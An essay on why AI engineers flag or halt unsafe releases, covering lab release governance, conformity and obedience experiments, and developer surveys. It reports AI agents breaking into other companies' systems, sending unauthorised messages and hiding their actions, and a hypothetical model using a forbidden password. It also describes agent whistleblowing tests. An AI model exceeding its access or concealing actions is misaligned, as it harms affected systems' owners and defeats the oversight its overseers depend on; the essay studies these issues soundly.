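# Why engineers stop or flag unsafe AI releases, and how colleagues influence them

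## What an engineer can do about an unsafe release, and what stands in the way

Engineers and researchers who build AI systems are often the first to see signs that a system could do serious harm, because they run the tests and read the logs, usually before anyone outside the company can use the model. Some tell a manager what they found, some go over the manager's head, a few resign or talk to journalists, and an unknown number say nothing. The choice depends partly on the evidence, but also on what their colleagues do, what others have lost by speaking up, and whether anyone with power has a duty to listen.

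To *flag* a danger is to tell a colleague or manager that something looks unsafe. To *halt* is to stop or postpone a release, a training run or a use of the system. Nearly any engineer can flag a danger, but hardly any can halt a release alone, so an engineer who wants a halt usually has to persuade someone else to order it.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over long periods) broke into other companies' systems, exchanged unauthorised messages and tried to hide what they had done.

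### How a model reaches release

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Their engineers first train a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides what follows into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, employees use the model while safety staff test whether it behaves as intended and monitor what it does. The last stage is external deployment, which is what people usually mean by release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so an engineer has more than one chance to object.

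OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets the rules for the final decision. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has reached a level of capability that could lead to severe harm and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough, and then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to go ahead and may do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

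The board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI (2025) said the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release over unresolved safety concerns. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and referred to the 2025 rules for how it governs deployment. Those rules may not last. OpenAI began to overhaul its safety controls in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

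Senior leaders have a similar role at Anthropic. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

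Employees can intervene in these processes at several points. They design the tests and interpret the results. OpenAI employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. Anthropic promises to show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Both companies run a channel for complaints, and Anthropic's accepts anonymous complaints and lets employees choose who receives them.

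Anthropic's channel covers possible breaches of its own policy. OpenAI's also covers concerns about how the company carries out its policy. Neither is well suited to an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the rules. Executives hold the final decision at both companies, so no engineer there has stop-work authority, the formal right of workers in some other industries to stop a task they think is unsafe.

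### The options, from cheapest to most expensive

Flagging an unsafe release takes only a conversation. If the manager agrees and can get the launch date moved, nothing more may be needed, and presumably most problems end this way. But the concern goes no further unless the person who hears it acts on it.

An engineer can *escalate* a concern by taking it past their manager to someone with more power to act, such as a safety committee or the board. This risks the manager's goodwill but gets the attention of people who can order a halt. Escalation overlaps with internal *whistleblowing*, which means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone inside the organisation who can act on it.

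An engineer can also refuse a task, such as signing off a test report or writing the code that switches the model on. A refusal delays a launch only if few other people can do the job. Colleagues who see the refusal also learn that at least one informed person thinks the problem is real. Visible disagreement or refusal by a colleague of similar rank is called *peer dissent*.

An engineer who resigns loses a salary, often company shares, and access to the evidence. The company then has one fewer person worried about the release. If the engineer leaves without explaining why, nobody may learn of the concern, since people often leave technology companies for ordinary reasons.

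An engineer who takes a concern to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public is engaging in external whistleblowing. This can bring in people the company does not control, but it carries the greatest risks. The engineer may face *retaliation* (dismissal, demotion or exclusion as punishment for raising a concern), a lawsuit over confidential information, or a claim under a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Anthropic's policy forbids using such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

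This order is rough. A well-known researcher with three job offers may find it easier to resign than to spend months fighting a manager, while someone whose visa depends on the job may find even refusing a task too dangerous. It can also be unclear what employees are allowed to say. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. They say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information; KJZZ reported both accounts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a *chilling effect*, in which people stay silent after seeing or hearing of someone being punished for speaking.

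### Five steps between seeing a danger and acting

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, tests whether a new model stays within its permissions when it works as an agent. The launch is on Thursday. On Tuesday she reruns an old test on the final version, and in 7 of 200 runs the model uses a password it found in a file and had been told not to touch. Three weeks earlier, a previous version did this in none of 200 runs.

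Before Ruth acts, she has to get through five steps: notice the danger, judge it serious, feel responsible for dealing with it, think that speaking will help, and accept the consequences for herself. The first three come from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley's 1970 account of why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. The other two matter more at work, where the bystander has a boss and a career. If she fails at any step, she stays silent. If four in five of the engineers who reached each step got past it, only about a third would act.

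Ruth *noticed* the problem because she reran a test without being asked. Colleagues affect this step well before any danger appears. If the team treats testing as finished once the report has gone to the committee, nobody looks at the final version, so nobody finds a problem that would take courage to raise.

*Judging it serious* is harder. The behaviour appeared in only seven of 200 runs, and using a borrowed password is far less serious than the severe harms covered by OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. But this sort of behaviour could lead to such harms. So Ruth looks at how her colleagues reacted. Two of them saw odd password use last week and carried on working, and she takes their calm as a sign that the matter is harmless.

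Psychologists call this informational influence, which means treating other people's behaviour as evidence about the facts. It is often sensible, because the two colleagues may know that the test is faulty. People seem to rely on it more when a question is both hard and important, such as how to interpret an ambiguous test result two days before a launch. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman, participants saw a suspect very briefly and then tried to pick him out of a line-up. Those who believed that their answers mattered followed a wrong group 51% of the time, compared with 35% for those who thought it was only an experiment.

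A problem arises when the two colleagues are calm because Ruth looks calm. *Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group privately doubt something, but each wrongly thinks the others don't. Each person treats the others' silence as an opinion, even though it doesn't show what they think.

An engineer *feels less responsible* as the number of reviewers grows. Ruth knows that a committee reads the test reports, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Each layer gives her a reason to suppose that somebody else will catch the problem. But the committee has the report from three weeks ago, with a zero in it. A colleague who tells her "you're the only one who has seen this" may do more to make her feel responsible than one who agrees that it looks bad.

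Whether Ruth *thinks that speaking will help* depends on what she has seen happen to earlier flags. With two days left, she may think it is too late, although OpenAI's rules, for example, let the advisory group fast-track an urgent report. If a colleague's flag moved a launch last year, hearing about it would give Ruth a reason to try, but she won't know that the flag worked if the colleague's manager fixed the problem quietly.

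The last step is *accepting the cost*. Colleagues affect this step through normative influence, the fear of standing out and of other people's disapproval. Ruth may be quite sure of her result and still not want to be the person who spoils a launch that forty others have worked on since spring. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. Flagging a problem is ordinary in a team that holds this belief strongly. If the belief is weak, someone has to go first, and people vary a good deal in their *threshold*, the number of others who must act before they will join.

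The two kinds of influence call for different remedies. An anonymous channel reduces the fear of standing out, but it does little for an engineer who stays silent because her colleagues' calm has convinced her that nothing is wrong. She needs to see the logs or learn what the others privately think. Even that may not be enough when several people must act at once. Suppose each member of Ruth's team learns from a confidential survey that most of them have doubts about the launch. Each still cannot be sure that the others read the result. The team lacks *common knowledge*, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A show of hands in a meeting would create it, but would also expose whoever raises a hand first.

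### Mistaken flags and the price of a halt

Ruth could be wrong. If the two versions of the model behaved alike, all seven bad runs would come from the same version by chance about 1.5% of the time, so a team that made a hundred such comparisons should expect one or two false alarms. Something more mundane, such as a change in the test's instructions, could also explain the difference. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a result above the warning level does not prove that the model has it. The company also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, which is a reason not to dismiss a small number.

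It makes sense to flag a release on much weaker evidence than a halt would require, because a mistaken flag takes a few hours of checking while a mistaken halt can delay work by weeks. But if a team flags everything, its reviewers will stop reading. Late in 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Precautions short of a halt also use resources. eWeek put the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20% during development.

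Some people at these companies also doubt that a halt by one developer makes anyone safer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An engineer who accepts this argument has a reason to stay silent even if they are not afraid to speak up.

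The argument is weaker than it looks in a case like Ruth's. It is about long pauses in the race between companies, and a week spent finding out why a model takes passwords hardly changes which company leads. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make the same argument, even if it is wrong. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, and its six-week delay came after the rewrite.

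### What leaves no record

When an engineer stays silent about a danger, researchers have no record of it. Successful flags are nearly as hard to find, because the company fixes the model or moves a release date it had never announced. The cases that become public are mostly those in which raising the concern internally failed or somebody lost a job, so they probably make speaking up look more dangerous and less useful than it usually is.

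OpenAI keeps internal records of its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not. Outsiders cannot count these decisions or reports, and the counts would be hard to interpret anyway, because a rise in reports could mean that danger has increased or that people are less afraid to report it.

Nobody appears to have published a field trial inside an AI company that varied the conditions under which engineers decide whether to stop or flag a release, for instance by showing only some teams their colleagues' objections before a launch. The evidence on Ruth's situation therefore comes from surveys of developers, accident inquiries, a small number of well-documented disputes, and laboratory experiments. Researchers controlled what colleagues did only in the experiments, where participants faced no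 upcoming launch and no risk of losing their jobs.

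## Experiments in which someone else refuses first

Ruth took her two colleagues' calm as a sign that the password problem was harmless. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested what happens when one or two people in the colleagues' position object instead. They hire actors to pose as fellow participants so they can control who objects, when, and whether anyone else joins in.

### One ally against a unanimous group

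In experiments that Solomon Asch began at Swarthmore College in 1951, a student looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone else in the room was an actor, and in most rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Students who did the task without a group made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In results from 123 students that Asch published in 1955, 36.8% of the students' answers were wrong when the actors gave a wrong answer first.

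Asch then told one of the actors to answer correctly. Errors fell to about 5% in the first experiments, and in 1955 he reported that such an ally cut them to about a quarter of the usual rate. Participants also erred less, about 9% of the time, when one actor broke with the group by picking a line even further off than the group's. So an objector may help colleagues say what they see even if the objection is mistaken.

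If the ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose back to roughly what they would have been without him. Some of his influence lasted if he instead left the room with an excuse. By analogy, an engineer who objects to a launch and then approves it could leave colleagues with little support, while one who objects and later changes jobs might still have helped them.

In interviews, Asch's participants said they doubted their own eyes (informational influence) and didn't want to look out of step (normative influence). An ally helps with both because he confirms what the participant sees and keeps them from being the only one to disagree.

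Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the basic experiment, without an ally, on 210 people they recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each participant sat in a row with five actors and answered fifth. The actors gave a wrong answer in six of the ten rounds, and participants followed them 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. The rate ranged from 10% to 47% across these rounds.

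About half the participants, chosen at random, earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer on top of the 20 francs everyone received. Their error rate was 25%. Franzen and Mader concede that a franc is not much, and larger sums might do more. But earlier experiments had mixed results on whether payment makes people conform more or less. In Baron's line-up experiment, people followed the group more when their answers mattered, but in an easy version money roughly halved the error rate, to 15%. In an online quiz with 391 people, Bhanot and Williamson found that payment pushed answers towards the most popular choice. People who badly want to be right seem to trust their own eyes if they can see clearly, and otherwise rely on other people. None of these experiments paid people for reporting wrongdoing, which other researchers have tested.

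Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion, and groups also influence opinions. Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said they should not. The average shift over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

Strong convictions offer some protection against majority pressure. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) describes an online discussion of torture in which students with a firm moral view resisted the majority better, both in public and in private. It also describes an experiment with 93 vegetarians and vegans, who avoided signing a petition for vegan food when the majority around them had refused, even though they already lived by the view it supported and signing would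 have taken little effort.

### Two colleagues who walk away

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes experiments at Yale University in which someone gave orders and someone appeared to get hurt. Asch's experiment had neither feature, so Milgram's are a closer match for an engineer whose manager wants to launch. The experimenter told a man acting as a teacher to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer. Each shock was 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he protested more insistently as the voltage rose. Of 40 men who sat at the machine alone, 26 (the well-known 65%) went all the way to 450 volts.

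Another 40 men did the task alongside two more teachers, both actors. After the 150-volt shock, when the learner made his first vehement protest, one actor said he would not go on and took a seat elsewhere in the room. After 210 volts, the other actor did the same. The experimenter then ordered the participant to carry on alone. Only 4 of the 40 went to the end. Of the about twenty variations Milgram tried, none undermined the experimenter's authority more than this one.

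The number of men who stopped at each stage gives some idea of how much each refusal contributed.

| Last shock the participant gave | Alone (40 men) | With two refusing teachers (40 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 150 volts | 1 | 1 |
| 150 to 195 volts (one actor has refused) | 7 | 12 |
| 210 volts (the other actor has just refused) | 0 | 12 |
| 225 to 435 volts | 6 | 11 |
| 450 volts | 26 | 4 |

When only one actor had refused, 12 of the 39 men still taking part stopped, compared with 7 of 39 over the same voltages among those who worked alone. Chance could easily produce that gap. After the other actor left, 12 of the remaining 27 stopped at once, while none of the men who worked alone stopped at that voltage. The evidence that two refusals matter is therefore much firmer than the evidence that one does. By then, though, the learner had also been protesting for longer, and the participant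 had just been left alone at the machine.

Milgram suggested eight reasons for the effect, several of which match the steps Ruth has to get through. Some men may never have considered stopping. One said the thought "didn't enter my mind until it was put there by the other two". Men who already suspected the shocks were wrong now had two people who agreed with them. Participants could also see that nothing much happened to a person who refused. Once the others had withdrawn, the remaining participant bore the responsibility for the next shock alone.

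The refusers also stayed in the room, so the participant had to give each further shock in front of two people who disapproved. One man said he quit because he did not want to seem "callous and cruel" to them. Milgram never ran a version in which the refusers went home, so it is hard to know how much their presence influenced participants. If it had a large effect, an engineer who resigns in protest gives up some influence over the colleagues who remain.

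Participants were poor judges of how much the actors had influenced them. Of the 36 who stopped, 27 said they would have stopped anyway. But only 14 of the 40 men who worked alone stopped. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about half of those 27 were wrong. Engineers who say their colleagues didn't influence them may also be wrong.

A refusal can also make the people who stay more determined to continue. One man who went to 450 volts explained that two people had already dropped out, and if he did too, the research might never get finished. Someone on a launch team could easily reason the same way after two colleagues have pulled out.

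In a further version, the two actors obeyed every order and told the participant that he couldn't quit. This made little difference, as 29 of 40 men went to the end, compared with 26 who did so alone. Milgram thought that anyone the group could have swayed was already obeying the experimenter. If the same holds in a company, colleagues who go along add little pressure once a manager has given a clear order. They may matter more before that, while people are still deciding what they think.

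In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts. They tested 14 features of the set-up together and found that eight independently predicted obedience. Group pressure to disobey had one of the largest effects. They estimated that it cut the odds of going to 450 volts to about a twelfth, with a margin of error from roughly a quarter to a fortieth. But only one of the 21 versions included such pressure, so this estimate rests on the same 40 men and isn't a replication.

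The synthesis also covers an experiment in which the participant only read out the words and someone else pressed the switch. In that version, 37 of 40 participants carried on to the end. Most people who work on a model are in a similar position, because they build or test one part of it and someone else releases it. In another experiment, two experimenters gave conflicting orders, and only 4 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. Open disagreement between leaders may make people about as likely to stop as refusals by colleagues do, though the sample was very small.

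### A replication in which one refusal made little difference

Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated part of the experiment under modern ethical rules. He ended each session once the participant had decided whether to go past 150 volts, because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end. Of 40 people who worked alone, 70% were willing to go on. Another 30 people first watched a fellow teacher, played by an actor, refuse to continue. Of these, 63% were willing to go on, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

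Burger had expected the refusal to influence participants. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2017), he reasoned that people in an unfamiliar situation look for information about how to behave, and that these participants had seen someone stop without suffering for it. He also noted that "a sample of one provides limited norm information".

The groups were so small that the result is compatible with anything from a 29-point fall in obedience to a 16-point rise. A single refuser may still have an effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that one refusal reliably leads others to stop obeying.

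The set-up also differed from the one at Yale in ways that could explain the result:

- Burger used one refuser, and Milgram used two.
- Burger's refuser stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to get out, so participants could put it down to nerves. Milgram's first refuser stopped just after a loud protest, when the participant probably had doubts of his own.
- Burger had told people several times that they could leave and keep their $50. They had less to learn from seeing someone else leave unharmed.

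Burger's early stopping point may matter even more. In Milgram's group version, 36 of the 40 men gave the next shock after the first actor refused at 150 volts, compared with 33 of the 40 who worked alone. If Milgram had ended his sessions there, he too would have found no sign that one person's refusal led others to refuse. The two experiments therefore conflict much less than a comparison of 10% with 63% suggests.

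One ally was probably enough in Asch's experiment because the pressure came from the group's unanimity, which a single dissenter breaks. In Milgram's shock experiments, the pressure came from a person in charge, who kept giving orders after the first refusal. Saying in a review meeting that a test result looks bad is more like Asch's task, while refusing to go ahead after an executive has ordered a launch is more like Milgram's. If the comparison holds, one objector may be enough to get others to flag a danger, but stopping a release may take two or more. This is a guess from a handful of small experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it at work.

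### Doubts about the classic studies

Milgram's reputation has suffered since researchers began reading his archive. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) draws on their work to argue that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, then edited his teaching film to play down resistance. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often pressed participants harder than the published script allowed.

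A more basic problem is that many participants may not have believed the shocks were real. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, argues that the visible stress on the recordings, which defenders of the experiments cite, doesn't prove that they did, because people show physical signs of stress even when they know a set-up is fake. She avoids the problem by using real, mildly painful shocks. Of about 800 volunteers she had tested, only 27 disobeyed her orders, 21 of them to spare the other person. This suggests that high obedience in a laboratory doesn't depend on participants doubting the shocks. Her figure isn't a better estimate of how many people would obey Milgram, though, because a mild shock to a fellow volunteer is much easier to justify than 450 volts to a screaming man.

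Critics also disagree about why participants obeyed. On one account, participants continued because they believed in the project and were glad to contribute to science. Caspar objects that such people should have continued in every version of the experiment, yet fewer did when the experimenter left the room. If the account is even partly right, the experiments may resemble an AI company more closely than the usual story of blind obedience suggests, because engineers who believe in their employer's mission have a similar reason to continue.

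A milder complaint about Asch's experiments is that textbooks tend to emphasise the roughly one third of answers that were wrong. Lönnqvist points out that about 68% of answers were correct even when the whole group was wrong, and that some participants never gave in.

Disbelief alone can't easily explain the effect of the refusers, because men in both of Milgram's groups could doubt the shocks, yet 26 went to the end in the group without refusers and 4 in the group with them. The actors' concern may have convinced doubters that the shocks were real, but that would still be a case of people learning from a colleague's refusal. Two walkouts in a row may also have made participants suspect that the experimenter wanted them to leave, which would be harder to apply to a company. So the direction of the effect is fairly credible despite these criticisms, but the fall from 65% to 10% is a poor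 guide to its size anywhere else.

### Refusing and reporting are different acts

In the shock experiments, participants could stop taking part, but they had nobody to report the experimenter to. Similarly, an engineer who declines to sign a test report has not yet told anyone who could halt the release. In 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment in which people could either refuse or report. At a university in Amsterdam, an experimenter asked 149 students to recommend a study on sensory deprivation to their friends. He mentioned that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. The students could write the recommendation, refuse, or alert a research ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox.

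About 77% wrote the recommendation, 14% refused, and 9% reported the experimenter. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Almost 65% said they would report it, and fewer than 4% said they would comply. They expected 37% of typical students to report it.

This gap between prediction and behaviour is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks engineers how they would react to an unsafe release. The 9% figure probably doesn't carry over to engineers. These students had only a few minutes to decide and no professional duty to report, but they also had no job to lose and could report by putting a form in a mailbox. No colleague objected first, so the experiment can't show whether seeing someone report makes others more likely to do so.

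In a survey at a large company and two experiments, Insiya Hussain and colleagues found that employees were less likely to raise an issue with a manager when they thought their co-workers also knew about it, because each felt less responsible for bringing it up. This voice bystander effect, as they called it in 2019, can leave a manager unaware of a fault that the whole team knows about.

This complicates the case for sharing evidence widely. If Ruth sends her seven bad runs to the whole team, her colleagues can no longer mistake someone who doesn't know about the problem for someone who isn't worried by it. But each of them also has a reason to assume that somebody else will tell the committee. She could avoid this by naming one person to report the result and setting a deadline. Milgram's refusers concentrated responsibility, because after they quit, one man was left in charge of the machine.

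Researchers have also tested whether AI agents will blow the whistle. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, cast copies of a language model as engineers and asked them to sign a doctored safety report. They ran the test 30 times at each of ten points in the model's training. At every point, at least 99% of the agents refused to sign. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to 36%, climbed back to 68%, and finished at 53%. The researchers suspect the dip arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found no such gap between refusing and reporting in the leading commercial models, which passed at least 93% of tests on resisting unsafe pressure and on reporting misconduct. Their agents had to tell the person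 accountable for the result, which may be easier than going to a regulator. These results are evidence about models, not people, because an AI agent has no salary or visa to lose and its developers decide what its training rewards.

### How colleagues receive a dissenter

People who refuse may lose their colleagues' goodwill, even if management does nothing to them. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez published four studies on this in 2008. In one, participants either worked on or only observed a mock burglary case in which the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. They then learned about a person who had refused to accuse anyone because the exercise was racist. Those who had done the task disliked the refuser, while those who had only observed it did not.

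The resentment seems to come from a threatened self-image. Participants who had complied expected the refuser to look down on them, and this expectation accounted for much of their dislike. The dislike disappeared when the researchers first asked them to write about a quality or value that mattered to them. Similarly, in Milgram's interviews, most of the men who stopped praised the two refusers, while one who went to the end said the two had come for an experiment and should have stuck with it.

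By the time someone on a launch team refuses, nearly everyone has already contributed to the model. An objection two days before release therefore implies that forty people have been helping to build something dangerous, while the same objection in the first week of testing accuses nobody. This is a reason to object early, but in the shock experiments an early refusal may have failed because participants had not yet seen any reason for it. An engineer might avoid both problems by flagging a doubt early and saving any refusal until there is evidence to show people. How the engineer objects may matter too, since asking colleagues to look at seven bad runs is less of a reproach than announcing that one's conscience forbids taking part.

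A company could try to remove the social risk of objecting by appointing someone to do it. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which a member argued the same case as a devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to come up with more and better ideas, while the devil's advocate tended to make them think of further arguments for what they already believed. People apparently find it easier to dismiss an objection when the person making it risks nothing by doing so.

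This is a warning for any safety team whose criticism has become a routine part of launches. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured how people thought about a problem, and nobody in their groups had to find a fault or stop a release. An appointed critic with access to the logs and time to rerun old tests on the final version could still find the seven bad runs that everyone else missed.

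## What software and AI developers report about raising concerns

Developers who talk to researchers about raising concerns describe a good deal of fear, but they also wonder whether speaking up would make any difference. If a developer refuses a task, someone else may finish it the following week, whereas in Milgram's laboratory the shocks stopped once the participant refused to give them.

### From a crane simulation to payday loans

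For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software developers about times when an employer or client wanted them to work on something they had ethical concerns about. They collected 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only a handful described a system that might malfunction and hurt someone, which is the kind of danger Ruth found.

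How employers responded to a concern depended heavily on how much of their plans it called into question. One developer raised concerns on two jobs, presumably with about equal courage, and got very different responses. On one job, he noticed a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Serious crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company investigated at once and traced the fault to a data entry error. On the other, he had to write a feature that rounded off the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

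Concerns about a company's whole business got even less far. A developer at a payday lender never raised his concern because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

Ruth's seven bad runs are closer to the crane fault, because she would be asking her company to fix a product it wants to sell. A colleague who thinks nobody should release such agents at all is closer to the payday lender case. Even a manager who shares a concern may still refuse to fix the problem. Another interviewee objected to an app that tracked workers' locations all day, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the site. His manager agreed with the concern but rejected the change as too much work.

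Some developers had more success when they appealed to their employer's interests. A researcher who worried about bias and surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a system that identified faces in favour of one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. He told them the team didn't have enough people for the harder project. Another developer, who feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. This is probably the closest case Widder and colleagues describe to one engineer halting a release.

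Refusals had mixed results. The man who objected to the location tracking resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Someone else turned down a contract, but the company hired another developer. He wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly, as another respondent had done when told to build a system for getting past spam filters. Leaving seems to have worked best where the employer couldn't easily find a replacement, so it may be less effective for an engineer on a launch team of forty.

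### Who can afford to object

Respondents often said that financial pressure made it harder to act. People found it easier if they had savings, had no dependants, or had parents who could take them in, and one interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country if they lose their jobs, because the visas depend on having an employer. Developers also felt they needed seniority to ask for a different project, and only organisations with plenty of other work could offer one.

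Developers who were protected from dismissal could still face threats to their careers. A director told one developer in the aid sector that he couldn't fire someone under contract, but that the sector was small and the developer's career in it was more or less over.

Hostile and hierarchical workplaces discouraged people from speaking up, which fits the idea of psychological safety, but some respondents found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One interviewee said remote work had made it easier to object because he cared less what his manager thought of him. A team's pleasantness may therefore not reliably predict whether its members will flag a danger, since they also have more goodwill to lose.

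Colleagues come up less often than managers in these accounts. One developer felt like an outcast for being the only person in the office with a concern, while another searched the staff directory for people who cared about the same things and started discussion groups with them. *Excuses, Excuses*, a rereading of earlier interviews with AI developers, found that they feel responsible for more than their job description but have no strong community to scrutinise the ethics of their choices. Hardly anyone in the study by Widder and colleagues mentioned unions, and organised protest of the kind Google's staff began in 2018 played almost no part. Colleagues may still have had considerable influence, because developers may be no better than Milgram's participants at noticing it.

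The study can't show how common these experiences are. Widder and colleagues recruited partly through online groups for people interested in software ethics and relied on what respondents remembered and were willing to admit. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time, and he didn't discuss any concerns about his work there.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

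When a project ends after a developer objects to it, the developer can easily overestimate how much the objection contributed. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They identified six categories of reasons from about 160 publications, then counted how often each came up in two sets of cases.

The first set of cases came from a public database of AI incidents, in which 91 of 2,109 entries involved an abandoned system. The second came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should have been abandoned. Most cases had several reasons.

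| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, experts or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Technical difficulties, including poor performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics, such as losing a leader's support | 10 | 9 |
| Shortage of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 | 9 |

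The figures here come from the paper's table. Some differ from those in its text, most of all for organisational dynamics, where the text gives 3 database cases instead of 10, but the contrast between the columns is far too large for these differences to matter. Much of that contrast comes from how the cases were found. People add a system to an incident database when it has caused a scandal, and 85% of the abandoned systems there were already in use. The survey gives a better view of projects that end quietly. Ethical concerns contributed to three of its 12 abandoned projects, each time alongside other reasons.

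Chappidi and Singh list employee resistance as one possible reason for abandoning a system, but it was not a recorded reason for any of the 12 abandoned projects. Three ended partly because people who were consulted advised against building them, and some of that advice may have come from staff. In the database cases, the pressure came mostly from users, advocacy groups and journalists.

The survey probably undercounts ethical objections, though. The researcher who got his team to drop face identification did so by talking about staffing, so his employer might well have recorded the decision as a shortage of resources. When Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline after criticism over misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned the cost of running it. Nobody knows how many ethical objections are recorded as budget problems, and the survey's 28 respondents are too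 few to find out.

An engineer who wants a halt may still be sensible to argue that a system doesn't work or costs too much. Ruth can honestly say that a model which ignores its permissions is a faulty product. But a halt justified by cost may last only until there is more money. Several of the practitioners expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project once they had more time or staff.

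### Specialists who depend on product teams

Larger companies employ people to look for such problems. Their work, usually called responsible AI, includes testing models for unfair results and documenting the models' risks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Early on, many developers didn't think ethical problems had anything to do with their work, and some staff had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". More recent studies describe specialist jobs, routine tests and internal review boards. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work less priority than other AI development.

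In 2023, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues described the obstacles facing specialists whose job was to raise issues. The specialists had to win the attention of product teams focused on launches, and they had few numbers to offer in companies that rewarded people for meeting numerical targets. Reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships they relied on. Raising an issue therefore became a personal risk for them.

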